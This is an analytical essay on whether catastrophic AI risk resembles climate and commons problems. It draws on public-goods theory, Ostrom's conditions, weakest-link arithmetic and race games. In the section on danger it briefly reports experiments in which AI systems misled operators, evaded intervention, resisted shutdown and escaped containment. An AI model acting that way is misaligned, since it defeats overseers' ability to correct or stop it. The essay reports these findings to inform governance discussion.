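# Advanced AI Risk as a Global Commons or Environmental Problem: The Analogy and Its Limits

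## What the comparison says and who has made it

A number of scientists, philosophers and officials compare the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with global environmental problems such as climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer. They think both have the same structure, in which a few firms and states profit from an activity, everybody bears the danger it creates, and no government can remove that danger alone. (The large amounts of electricity and water that AI's data centres use are a separate matter.) If the structure is the same, fifty years of work on environmental treaties, scientific panels and pollution taxes may help the people now writing rules for AI, but borrowed remedies may fail where the problems differ.

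### The economic and legal terms

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, when a coal-fired power station generates electricity for its customers, its carbon dioxide warms the climate for everyone. Neither the owner nor the customers pay for that warming, so the station burns more coal than it would if they did.

Economists classify the thing under threat by whether people who do not pay can be kept out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers from Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere, gives examples of each combination.

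| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers can keep people out** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Nobody can keep people out** | Common-pool resource: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

A *common-pool resource* is usually at risk of overuse. Each fishing boat gains from one more catch, but all the boats share the loss of breeding stock, so the fishery shrinks. *Public goods* tend to be undersupplied because of *free riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. For example, a country that keeps burning coal while its neighbours cut their emissions gets the same cooler climate as they do.

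The terms "externality" and "public good" often describe the same situation from opposite sides. In climate change, for example, carbon dioxide emissions are the externality and the stable climate they disturb is the public good. Writers on AI switch between the two terms, usually without saying so.

Lawyers add two more terms. *Transboundary harm* is damage that an activity in one state does in another, as when sulphur from one country's chimneys falls as acid rain on another's lakes. *Global commons*, in the strict legal sense, means areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. In a looser sense, it means any resource or condition on which all humanity depends, such as the climate. Only the looser sense can apply to AI, because AI laboratories and data centres are located in particular states and subject to their laws.

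### The danger, and who builds the systems

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. It could result from malicious use, where people use a capable system for mass violence, or from *loss of control*, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about its probability, but there are warning signs. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, reports that AI systems in experiments have misled their operators, evaded intervention and acted to protect themselves, mostly in simulations. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI,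 an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, China's main AI standards body covered similar industry reports in September 2026, including cases of systems resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment.

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but very few organisations build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, with Chinese companies close behind. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and which Xue and Chen call the largest open-source model in the world. By their count, only a handful of countries have mastered the whole technology, and most of the core research happens in China and the United States.

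### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and conclusions, the comparison runs like this:

1. Developers of frontier AI, and the states that host them, keep much of the gain from building more capable systems, in revenue and in economic and military advantage.
2. A catastrophe from one of those systems would harm people everywhere, including people who never use AI and people in countries that build none.
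3. No state can protect its own population by regulating only the developers on its own territory.
4. A developer or state that spends money on safety, or slows down for safety's sake, pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit.
5. Developers and states that act separately will therefore invest less in safety than would be best for all of them together.
6. They therefore need joint rules, and some means of enforcing them.

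A self-interested state underinvests in precautions because it bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are 20 states, and a precaution costs the state that takes it 10 units and spares each of the 20 an expected loss of 1. The precaution is worth 20 to the world but only 1 to the state that pays for it, so that state does nothing. In general, if a precaution costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* states, a self-interested state takes it only when *b* > *c*, although the states as a group would profit whenever *nb* > *c*. No state therefore takes a precaution whose cost lies between *b* and *nb*. Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about companies, arguing that a firm cannot capture the full benefit of a safer system but must pay for making it safe out of its own profits.

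But the example gives every state the same small share of the stakes. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that a group member with enough to gain will supply a public good by itself, even if others benefit too. A state that stood to lose 12 units in the example would spend the 10 units itself. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for the great powers, and it matters more for AI than for most pollution, since the United States and China would each lose everything if humanity went extinct. A government that believed in the danger would have a selfish reason to prevent it. But fear of falling behind a rival could still hold it back, and Blomquist and colleagues expect that great powers deciding separately may go on racing each other.

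Many governments accept the premise that no state can protect itself alone. The Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the first international summit on AI safety and signed by both the United States and China, describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Xue and Chen argue on technical grounds that because many applications rest on similar underlying models, one shared flaw could make systems fail in many countries at once. Still, the premise is truer of some states than others. The United States can regulate several of the leading developers directly. A country with no developers cannot do this, though it is no less exposed to the danger.

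### Three different claims

People who use environmental language for AI may be making any of three claims, and an author sometimes makes more than one without noticing.

The claim that *AI risk is like pollution* is about harm, and the natural remedy is to restrain whoever causes it through limits, taxes or liability. The claim that *AI safety is a public good* is about protection, and suggests that governments should pay for more safety research than the market would and spread the results. People who call *AI itself a commons to be shared* are talking about benefits, and want wider access to models, training and computing power, above all for poorer countries.

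A reader can accept any one of these three claims and reject the others. The claims can also conflict in practice. Open-source release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, is an obvious way to share AI, but the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that the risks of such releases grow as the models become more powerful. Economists dispute whether "public good" and "commons" are the right categories, but the three claims need separating either way, because for most of the framing's history people have shifted between them.

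### From the pause letter to the Venice statement

The free-rider argument appeared early. In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, Tim Juvshik, a philosopher at Clemson University, replied that good intentions would not produce such a pause. A company that stopped would fall behind its competitors, who would still benefit from whatever safety the pause provided. Countries faced the same problem, because China and Japan could carry on with AI research if the United States regulated it. Juvshik called climate change "a particularly close parallel", because neither greenhouse gases nor the risks of AI stay in the country that produces them. He cited the Paris Agreement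 of 2015, the main global climate accord, as a warning about agreements that nobody can enforce. He proposed regulation with real penalties, from heavy fines to the closure of laboratories, and cooperation among governments to make it global.

Juvshik's article explains the incentive problem well but is less precise about what the shared good is. Juvshik likens AI itself to a city subway and calls both public goods because AI could do so much useful work. But a subway can exclude people with ticket barriers, and an AI company can exclude them by charging for its product. The free-rider argument needs safety, rather than AI itself, to be the public good. Juvshik also focuses on fairly modest dangers, chiefly misinformation, so the later argument draws on the article more for its logic than for its account of what is at stake.

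The most famous statement of the stakes, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". It did not mention the environment. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Climate scientists did, but the release takes its historical precedent from nuclear weapons. It quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and presents cooperation against nuclear war as the model to follow. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) still cites nuclear weapons, along with infectious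 diseases, as global risks that governments have managed before, even though Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was once the United Nations' envoy on climate change.

The 2023 statement ranks the danger of AI but does not cover who gains from AI or why developers might neglect safety, so it supports only the premise that the risk is worldwide. The list of signatures is more suggestive, because the heads of three competing laboratories signed a warning of extinction and all three laboratories went on building AI. The free-rider argument predicts this behavior, but we would also expect it if each laboratory believed that its own systems would be safer than a rival's.

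The scientists themselves began using the language of environmental economics in 2024. A Chinese report titled *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. From 6 to 8 September, Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, which was hosted by a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) also lists Hinton and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan as participants. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the meeting, warns that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity. Its central argument is that the global nature of these risks "makes it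 necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

That inference skips a step, because protection against a global danger is not always a public good. In economics, a good is public only if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Preventing a catastrophe meets both conditions, since everyone on Earth is spared and one country's survival takes nothing from another's. The means of producing safety may not meet them. A company can keep a testing method secret, and skilled researchers can work in only one place at a time. Blomquist and colleagues therefore separate the core good from the tools that provide it.

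The scientists in Venice drew practical proposals from the idea. They wanted governments to set up national AI safety authorities linked through an international body, with registers of powerful models, reports of incidents, and "tripwires", danger signs agreed in advance that would trigger a response. Developers would have to present a safety case before deploying any model that passed certain capability thresholds. A safety case is a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and other states claim. Published versions of the proposals differ on how much they would pay. The IDAIS text in a public archive of AI policy documents gives the amount as "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development,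 while the version in Gardels's *Noema* magazine article, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, has an eventual target of one third.

For the climate comparison, the statement's most important request is political. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities", but did not ask them to stop competing. States probably cannot separate safety from that competition, because some safety research also makes systems more capable. Although the statement did more than any other text to spread the public-good idea, Gardels, reporting from the meeting in *Noema*, compared the meeting with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards.

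Later the same month, Bengio and the policy scholar Alondra Nelson sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed at the UN General Assembly. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* describes its aim as fostering AI as a global public good. Within about three weeks, Bengio had endorsed two different claims in nearly the same words, one about AI safety and the other about AI itself.

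### What Chinese officials mean by the phrase

China's government has used the phrase "public good" more than any other government, mostly to describe AI itself. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI "can be an international public good that enriches all of humanity", in an American translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) rendered the phrase as "global public good" for foreign readers. At the same session Xi called on China to "win superiority" in AI, which is hard to reconcile with a good that belongs to everyone. Three months later, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) said that AI is, rather than can be, "an international public good that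 benefits humanity". The plan covers safety separately, as the tenth of its thirteen points.

By July 2026 the phrase had also come to mean things that China supplies. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening that year's World AI Conference, Xi (2026) described China as "committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and promised 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. He also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which had 29 founding members according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). An economist would not call a training place a public good, since the organisers decide who gets one and each place taken leaves one fewer for others.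 Here the phrase means something closer to "a service to the world", and it belongs with the claim that AI is something to share.

The claim about safety does circulate in China, mainly among scholars. Xue Lan, who had been in Venice, wrote with Chen Ying in August 2026 that all nations should treat the security, reliability and control of AI as "vital international public goods". But they apply the same label to open-source models, the Shanghai organisation and training for developing countries. Another Tsinghua scholar, in the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), attributes the slogan "AI safety is a global public good" to China as a whole and interprets it as a political challenge to Western dominance over how AI risk is defined. Critics from poorer countries make the related complaint that talk of global goods can hide who holds power.

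There are some signs that official concern has moved closer to the scientists'. In the same speech of July 2026, Xi promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, but she doubts that Chinese leaders mean by it what safety researchers mean. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, says Beijing treated the safety of the most powerful models as a remote problem while Chinese companies lagged, and began to take it more seriously as they neared the frontier.

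## What kind of shared good is at stake

Writers on AI use "public good" and "commons" almost interchangeably, but confusing the two may lead to the wrong policy. The usual remedy for an overused common-pool resource is to limit who may use it and how much, while the usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is to pay for more of it.

### Where the parts of AI belong

The parts of AI belong in different cells of the earlier table of goods, depending on whether suppliers can stop people from using them (*excludable*) and whether one person's use leaves less for others (*rivalrous*).

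| | Excludable? | Rivalrous? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety from an AI catastrophe** | No | No | Public good |
| **Safety knowledge** | Only while its owner keeps it secret or holds a patent | No | Club good at first, public good after publication |
| **Compute** | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| **Training data** | Often, through licences and access controls | No, though upkeep takes scarce labour | Club good, or public good if openly published |
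| **AI capability** | Yes, until the developer publishes the model | Barely, though running a model takes compute | Club good, then close to a public good |

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is the simplest case. A chip being used for one company's training run cannot be used for another's at the same time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a taxonomy of shared AI resources, adds that it is easy to exclude people from using chips, because chips are easy to detect and count and very few firms make them. Blomquist and colleagues put research money and skilled people in the same category.

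Copying a collection of text leaves the original intact, so training data is not rivalrous. But it is excludable, because owners can refuse access, and Garrido-Merchán reports that the supply of openly licensed data is shrinking as more of them do. AI capability is also excludable while a company only sells access to a model, since it can close a customer's account. The company loses that control once it publishes the model's weights (the parameters set in training), because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model.

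Safety knowledge also tends to spread beyond its creators. Blomquist and colleagues expect secrecy and patents to contain it only temporarily, since AI researchers have usually published their papers and code freely. They also recognize that a government might hoard it to keep a technological lead over rivals.

None of the five belongs in the same category as ocean fish, except perhaps one small part of safety knowledge. Garrido-Merchán points out that a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions, becomes less reliable when the questions leak into training data, because a model can then do well on a safety test by having seen the answers. Anyone can use the benchmark, and careless use spoils it for everyone else.

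### The lighthouse objection

The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described a pasture open to every herder. The herders keep adding animals until the grass is gone, just as fishing boats empty a shared fishery.

Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, like the light from a lighthouse. One ship's use of the light leaves no less for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships that have not paid. A common pasture differs because each grazing animal leaves less grass for the others. On this view, the commons is the wrong model for AI safety. Restricting access would help nobody, and the main questions are how much safety to provide and who should pay for it.

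Two management scholars, Agafonow and Pérez, reply in a 2026 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They grant that nobody takes anything out of the commons, but write that AGI "poses an additive global commons tragedy, not subtractive". Developers add risk to a world that everyone shares, much as factories put smoke into the air. Hardin had extended his own argument in the same way, from grazing to sewage and fumes.

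The arithmetic mostly supports them. Suppose each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* times *p* as long as the total is small. Ten developers with a 1% chance each produce a total risk of 9.6%, almost the same as the simple sum of 10%. Each new developer adds nearly a full percentage point to everybody's danger, just as each new chimney adds its smoke. (At higher levels the sum overstates the danger. Fifty such developers produce about 39%, not 50%.)

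A defender of the commons view can argue that the limited resource is the total risk the world is willing to accept. If governments agreed to tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe, five developers at 1% each would use up the allowance and a sixth would have to stay out. Climate policy uses a similar idea, the carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. But scientists can estimate a carbon budget far more precisely than anyone can measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe.

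Much of this dispute is about words, but the choice of word affects the remedy. Agafonow and Pérez, who see developers as something like polluters, would restrict access to specialised chips as tightly as access to uranium, allow only authorised laboratories to have them, and require developers to test AGI inside isolated computer systems.

Agafonow and Pérez's evidence on self-regulation comes from comparing OpenAI's ownership and control arrangements with those of a nonprofit corporation, the form that AI experts had suggested as more trustworthy. They conclude that OpenAI's rules to stop its financial backers from interfering in its decisions failed to produce self-restraint. OpenAI is only one company, but its case is telling because its founders set it up as a nonprofit to keep commercial pressure away from the technology.

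The pasture analogy fits AI worst on ownership. A traditional cure for overgrazing is to give the land to one owner, who then bears the whole loss if the grass is ruined and so has a reason to protect it. A sole owner of AGI would still impose most of the danger on other people, as a polluter does, so AI risk is closer to pollution than to overgrazing, if it is a commons problem at all. Agafonow and Pérez list monopoly control of AGI by belligerent or profit-seeking groups among the worst outcomes, alongside an AGI that nobody controls.

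### Safety work that also raises capability

If safety is a public good, governments should pay for more of it and share the results. Blomquist and colleagues, whose report came out of Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in March 2025, explain why that is harder than it sounds. They divide the shared goods in AI safety into three layers:

- The technical layer consists of safe and reliable systems, along with the testing tools and safety protocols that help to make them so.
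- The knowledge layer is scientific understanding of what AI can do and how it fails.
- The institutional layer covers rules, procedures for responding to incidents, and the trained staff who apply them.

The layers help explain why international statements that sound alike call for different things. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the Venice scientists' statement as being about technical safety measures, the Manhattan Declaration as being about scientific knowledge, and the 2024 Shanghai report as being about the ability to govern.

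The main difficulty is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Safety measures often need advanced AI to work, and safety research can make AI more advanced. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may help people supervise the model and also help them build a more powerful one. A state that shares such work could strengthen a rival. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary improvements as safety work.

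Blomquist and colleagues try to distinguish work that states can safely share ("separable") from work they cannot ("entangled"). The separable work consists of tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, audits and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), reliability improvements and *scalable oversight* (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) are classed as entangled. For this work they suggest trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure, so that states can spread the main safety methods without revealing sensitive details.

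The division is useful but not very comforting, because much of the work that bears most directly on loss of control is on the entangled list. The separable list has more testing and administration. Evaluation appears on both lists because more capable systems need more sophisticated tests.

Pollution control rarely has this problem, since a filter on a chimney does not make the furnace more powerful. The nearest environmental parallel is the rebound effect, described in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners use the savings to produce more, which reduces the environmental gain.

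### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good also depends on how separate contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues borrow three patterns from economics (weakest link, single best shot and aggregate effort) and find examples of each in AI safety.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the *weakest link* in 1983 with a low-lying island where each resident maintains the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is. For AI, suppose ten developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, their failures are independent, and one failure is a disaster for everyone. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With fifty developers it drops to about 61%, even though each is as careful as before. For fifty developers to have a 99% chance overall, each would need about a 99.98% chance.

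A government can also use these sums to decide where to direct its efforts. If nine developers are each 99.9% safe and a tenth is 90% safe, the chance that all ten stay safe is 89%. Making the nine perfect would raise it only to 90%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% would raise it to 98%. The right policy for a weakest-link problem is therefore a minimum standard that covers everyone, with help or pressure for whoever falls short. Blomquist and colleagues accordingly want basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, and compare this to watching for disease outbreaks in every country.

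*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (*Management Science*, 2025) supports the point with a model that assumes safe AGI is possible and that some funders will accept lower profits to pay for it. Even then, a well-intentioned developer cannot minimise the harm from other firms' unrestricted products, because it can only compete with those products for users.

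But the calculation holds only if failures are independent. If all ten developers built on the same model and would fail together, the overall figure would stay near 99% and the number of developers would hardly matter. Competition could instead make the result worse by lowering each developer's standard of care.

With a *best-shot* good, only the most successful attempt counts. Suppose ten research teams each have an independent 10% chance of discovering a method that makes advanced AI reliably safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the other teams' failures cost only the money spent on them. It also matters little if most countries contribute nothing, as long as someone funds the work. The right policy is to concentrate money on the most important problems, back several different approaches (ten teams trying the same idea have little more chance of success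 than one), and make sure that everyone can use the answer. Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets its specification, as a possible target. *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, a call to action on extreme risks from frontier models, similarly proposes focused, science-driven international cooperation that could produce concrete solutions quickly, alongside broader diplomacy.

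But a discovery protects people only if developers use it. Once a team finds the method, the best-shot problem becomes a weakest-link problem, because any developer who leaves the method out puts everyone at risk.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an *aggregate effort* problem, in which only the total matters. Suppose ten countries need to cut 20 units between them, at 2 units each. If one refuses, the other nine can still reach the target by cutting about 2.2 units each. Policy for this kind of good therefore sets a total and divides it up, and it can still work if a few participants defect. In the weakest-link example, no amount of extra care by nine developers makes up for the tenth's lack of care.

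Blomquist and colleagues put shared safety standards in the aggregate group and compare them with the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part. That placement is doubtful because their main worry about such standards, that developers will move to places with lighter rules, is a weakest-link failure. Incident reports and money for safety research are better examples of the aggregate group, because each contribution adds to the total no matter who makes it.

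This difference weakens the climate comparison most. Environmental negotiators have much experience dividing up totals, but the chance that some developer causes a catastrophe does not behave like a total when one developer is much more dangerous than the rest. The three patterns also differ in whether additional teams help. More teams help when they search for safety methods but increase the risk when they train frontier systems, and because of the safety-capability paradox, the same laboratory often does both.

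### The case for a global commons

Environmental researchers make a broader case for the word "commons". *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet Planetary Health*) sorts the risks of AI into social, planetary and safety domains. It argues for governing AI as a global commons because these domains affect one another and share root causes, including the pursuit of monopoly power over AI. O'Neill and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the *Lancet* article, give an example of one domain affecting another: misinformation from AI weakens public institutions, which then do a worse job of overseeing safety.

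Creutzig and colleagues identify data, energy and compute as things regulators could act on across all three domains. A limit on compute, for example, could save electricity and slow the training of dangerous systems. O'Neill and colleagues suggest caps on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets".

Such a cap would probably work better for the climate than for safety. Power stations damage the climate by burning fuel, so a limit on energy use limits the harm directly. For catastrophic risk, energy use is only a rough indicator of how capable a system might be, and it becomes outdated. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem is halving in size every three months. At that rate, it would be one-sixteenth of its original size after a year, so a fixed cap would permit more capable systems every year.

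The reasons for calling AI a commons are also rather loose. O'Neill and colleagues say that AI fits commons governance because it is global, fast-moving, full of externalities and collective-action problems, and of concern to many groups, but all of this is equally true of a banking crisis. In their list of policies, they propose the global commons as a remedy for unequal power between countries. To align AI with human values, they propose other measures, such as preferring AI tools to systems that act by themselves. They use "commons" mostly to make a claim about who should have a say in AI and a share in it. Kostakis and Tympas (2025) use the word in a related sense in *AI as commons*, to argue for AI that communities control.

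A lawyer would object to calling frontier AI a global commons because it sits in data centres on national territory. Environmental scholars have answered the same objection with the idea of *planetary commons*, which covers the natural systems that keep the Earth livable as well as the high seas and Antarctica. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2024) quotes Joyeeta Gupta of the University of Amsterdam, who notes that these systems often lie inside sovereign states and that any duty to look after them must therefore meet standards of justice. The Amazon rainforest is one example. By analogy, a laboratory in California could be under American law and still be everyone's concern. But the world asks Brazil to give up income to preserve something valuable, so Brazil can reasonably ask for compensation. The United States and China would have a weaker claim, because the world would be asking them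 to restrain something dangerous from which they profit most.

### Ostrom's conditions

If part of AI is a commons, the best evidence on how to run one comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She showed that a commons with no rules, like the pasture Hardin described, is rare. The irrigation systems, fisheries and forests she studied usually belonged to a definite group of users who made their own rules, and some had lasted for centuries. In 1990 she set out eight conditions that the long-lived examples tended to share. The table illustrates each condition with an imaginary fishery and gives the nearest equivalent for frontier AI.

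| Ostrom's condition | In a fishery | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which boats may fish which waters | A list of the developers and systems that the rules cover |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Shorter seasons where stocks are low | Heavier duties for the developers who create the most danger |
| Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them | Fishers vote on net sizes | A voice for the public as well as for developers |
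| Monitors who answer to the users | Wardens count the catch | Inspectors check large training runs |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | A warning, a fine, then loss of the licence | A fine, then loss of access to chips |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A harbour committee | A technical panel for contested findings |
| Outside governments respect the users' right to organise | The state leaves the village to set its own rules | Governments let developers agree on safety rules |
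| Smaller bodies nested inside larger ones | Village, district and regional councils | Company, national and international bodies |

Garrido-Merchán uses these eight conditions to assess how people already share AI resources, rating current practice on each condition for five layers of AI (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy) on a four-point scale. Arrangements for sharing data are the most developed. Monitoring is strong for compute and models, because chips are easy to count and there are established ways to document a model. Graduated penalties are among the weakest areas. For example, when hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' records, their only penalty for a member that sends in corrupted results is expulsion. Garrido-Merchán calls the ratings "a map, not a measurement", and they rest on one author's reading of the literature.

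Existing schemes also tend to give users access to the resource without a share in decisions about it. Garrido-Merchán's example is the US National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers publicly funded computing but lets administrators, not users, decide who gets it. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, does better on nesting, since national centres operate within a body for the whole Union.

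These conditions are about sharing useful things, and they apply less well to catastrophic risk. Monitoring applies best, for the reason Garrido-Merchán gives. Penalties apply poorly, because expelling a hospital from a joint project protects the project, but a frontier developer that leaves a safety agreement can keep training outside it. Garrido-Merchán treats openness as a necessary first step towards a shared model, but it may add to the danger because more people could misuse the system. The taxonomy cites 2024 research that found little evidence of extra harm from open models, but the open models of 2026 are far more capable.

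Ostrom's third condition raises a deeper problem. Fishers who make the rules for their fishery go hungry if the fish disappear, so they have a strong reason to keep the rules. With frontier AI, a few companies make the decisions, and billions of people who have no say in them share the danger. The companies' staff would die in a catastrophe too, but they also stand to profit if nothing goes wrong. Polluters and the people downwind of them are in much the same position, and governments have generally had to intervene.

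O'Neill and colleagues most favour Ostrom's idea of *polycentric* governance, in which several centres of authority operate at the same time. This would suit a weakest-link danger better if the authorities' responsibilities overlapped. When several authorities check the same developer, one can catch what another misses, whereas if each country supervises only its own developers, the most careless supervisor determines much of the risk. Two inspectors who each miss one dangerous flaw in ten would together miss only one in a hundred, if their errors were independent. Blomquist and colleagues would build upwards from national and regional rules, as happened with aviation, nuclear power and food. But safety rules in those industries often followed local accidents that the rest of the world survived.

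## Incentives: pollution, overfishing and the race to build AI

A polluter's behaviour is easy to explain, because other people bear nearly all the damage. It is harder to see why the heads of AI laboratories who signed the 2023 extinction statement kept building AI, since extinction would kill them too. Economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to look for the reason.

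### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the game in *Against racing to AGI* to present the view that rival states are bound to race each other to AGI, which they then reject. In the table, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

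| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. A promise to hold back would not help, since each state would gain by breaking it.

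The *stag hunt* comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hunts a hare** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best by staying at his post if B stays, and by going after a hare if B leaves. The game therefore has two equilibria, a good one in which both stay and a bad one in which both leave. A hunter who leaves does so because he doubts that the other will stay.

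The two games require different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing cheating. In a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat on a partner who keeps the agreement, so the players mostly need good evidence that the others are keeping it.

### What a developer gains and what it risks

Suppose a developer can earn 100 from a new system that is worth 300 to society as a whole but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost the developer 200 and the whole world, including the developer, 10,000.

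| | Developer | Whole society |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain** | 100 | 300 |
| **Expected loss** | 5% of 200 = 10 | 5% of 10,000 = 500 |
| **Expected value** | +90 | −200 |

The developer builds the system even though society would be better off without it, which so far is an ordinary externality. A developer acting alone would stop only if it stood to lose more than 2,000 in a catastrophe, because a 5% chance of losing 2,000 offsets the 100 it hopes to earn. People who expect to die in the catastrophe may well value their loss at more than that.

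The calculation changes if a rival will build an equally risky system when this developer does not, and only the first system matters. The developer can then expect +90 if it builds and −10 if it holds back, since it still faces the 5% risk from the rival's system. Holding back gives up the whole gain of 100 without reducing the danger. The difference stays at 100 even if the developer would lose two million in a catastrophe, because the risk of that loss is the same either way.

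An AI developer's restraint may do no good at all, whereas an emitter of carbon dioxide does some good by holding back but isn't rewarded for it. Suppose a factory earns 100 by burning coal that does 300 of damage around the world, and its owners bear a millionth of the damage. They burn the coal because their share of the damage is close to nothing. If they stopped, the world would avoid most of the damage whatever other factories did. It would not avoid all of it, because leaving coal unburned lowers the price a little and somebody else burns more.

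The developer's excuse that its choice makes no difference is valid only if just one system matters. If both developers build and either system can fail, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If one developer held back, the chance would fall to 5% and the world's expected loss would fall by 475. The developer would still build, because holding back would leave it about 90 worse off, but it would be much more like a polluter because its choice would add to the risk.

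Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out the single-winner case in general. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability *π*, and if it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

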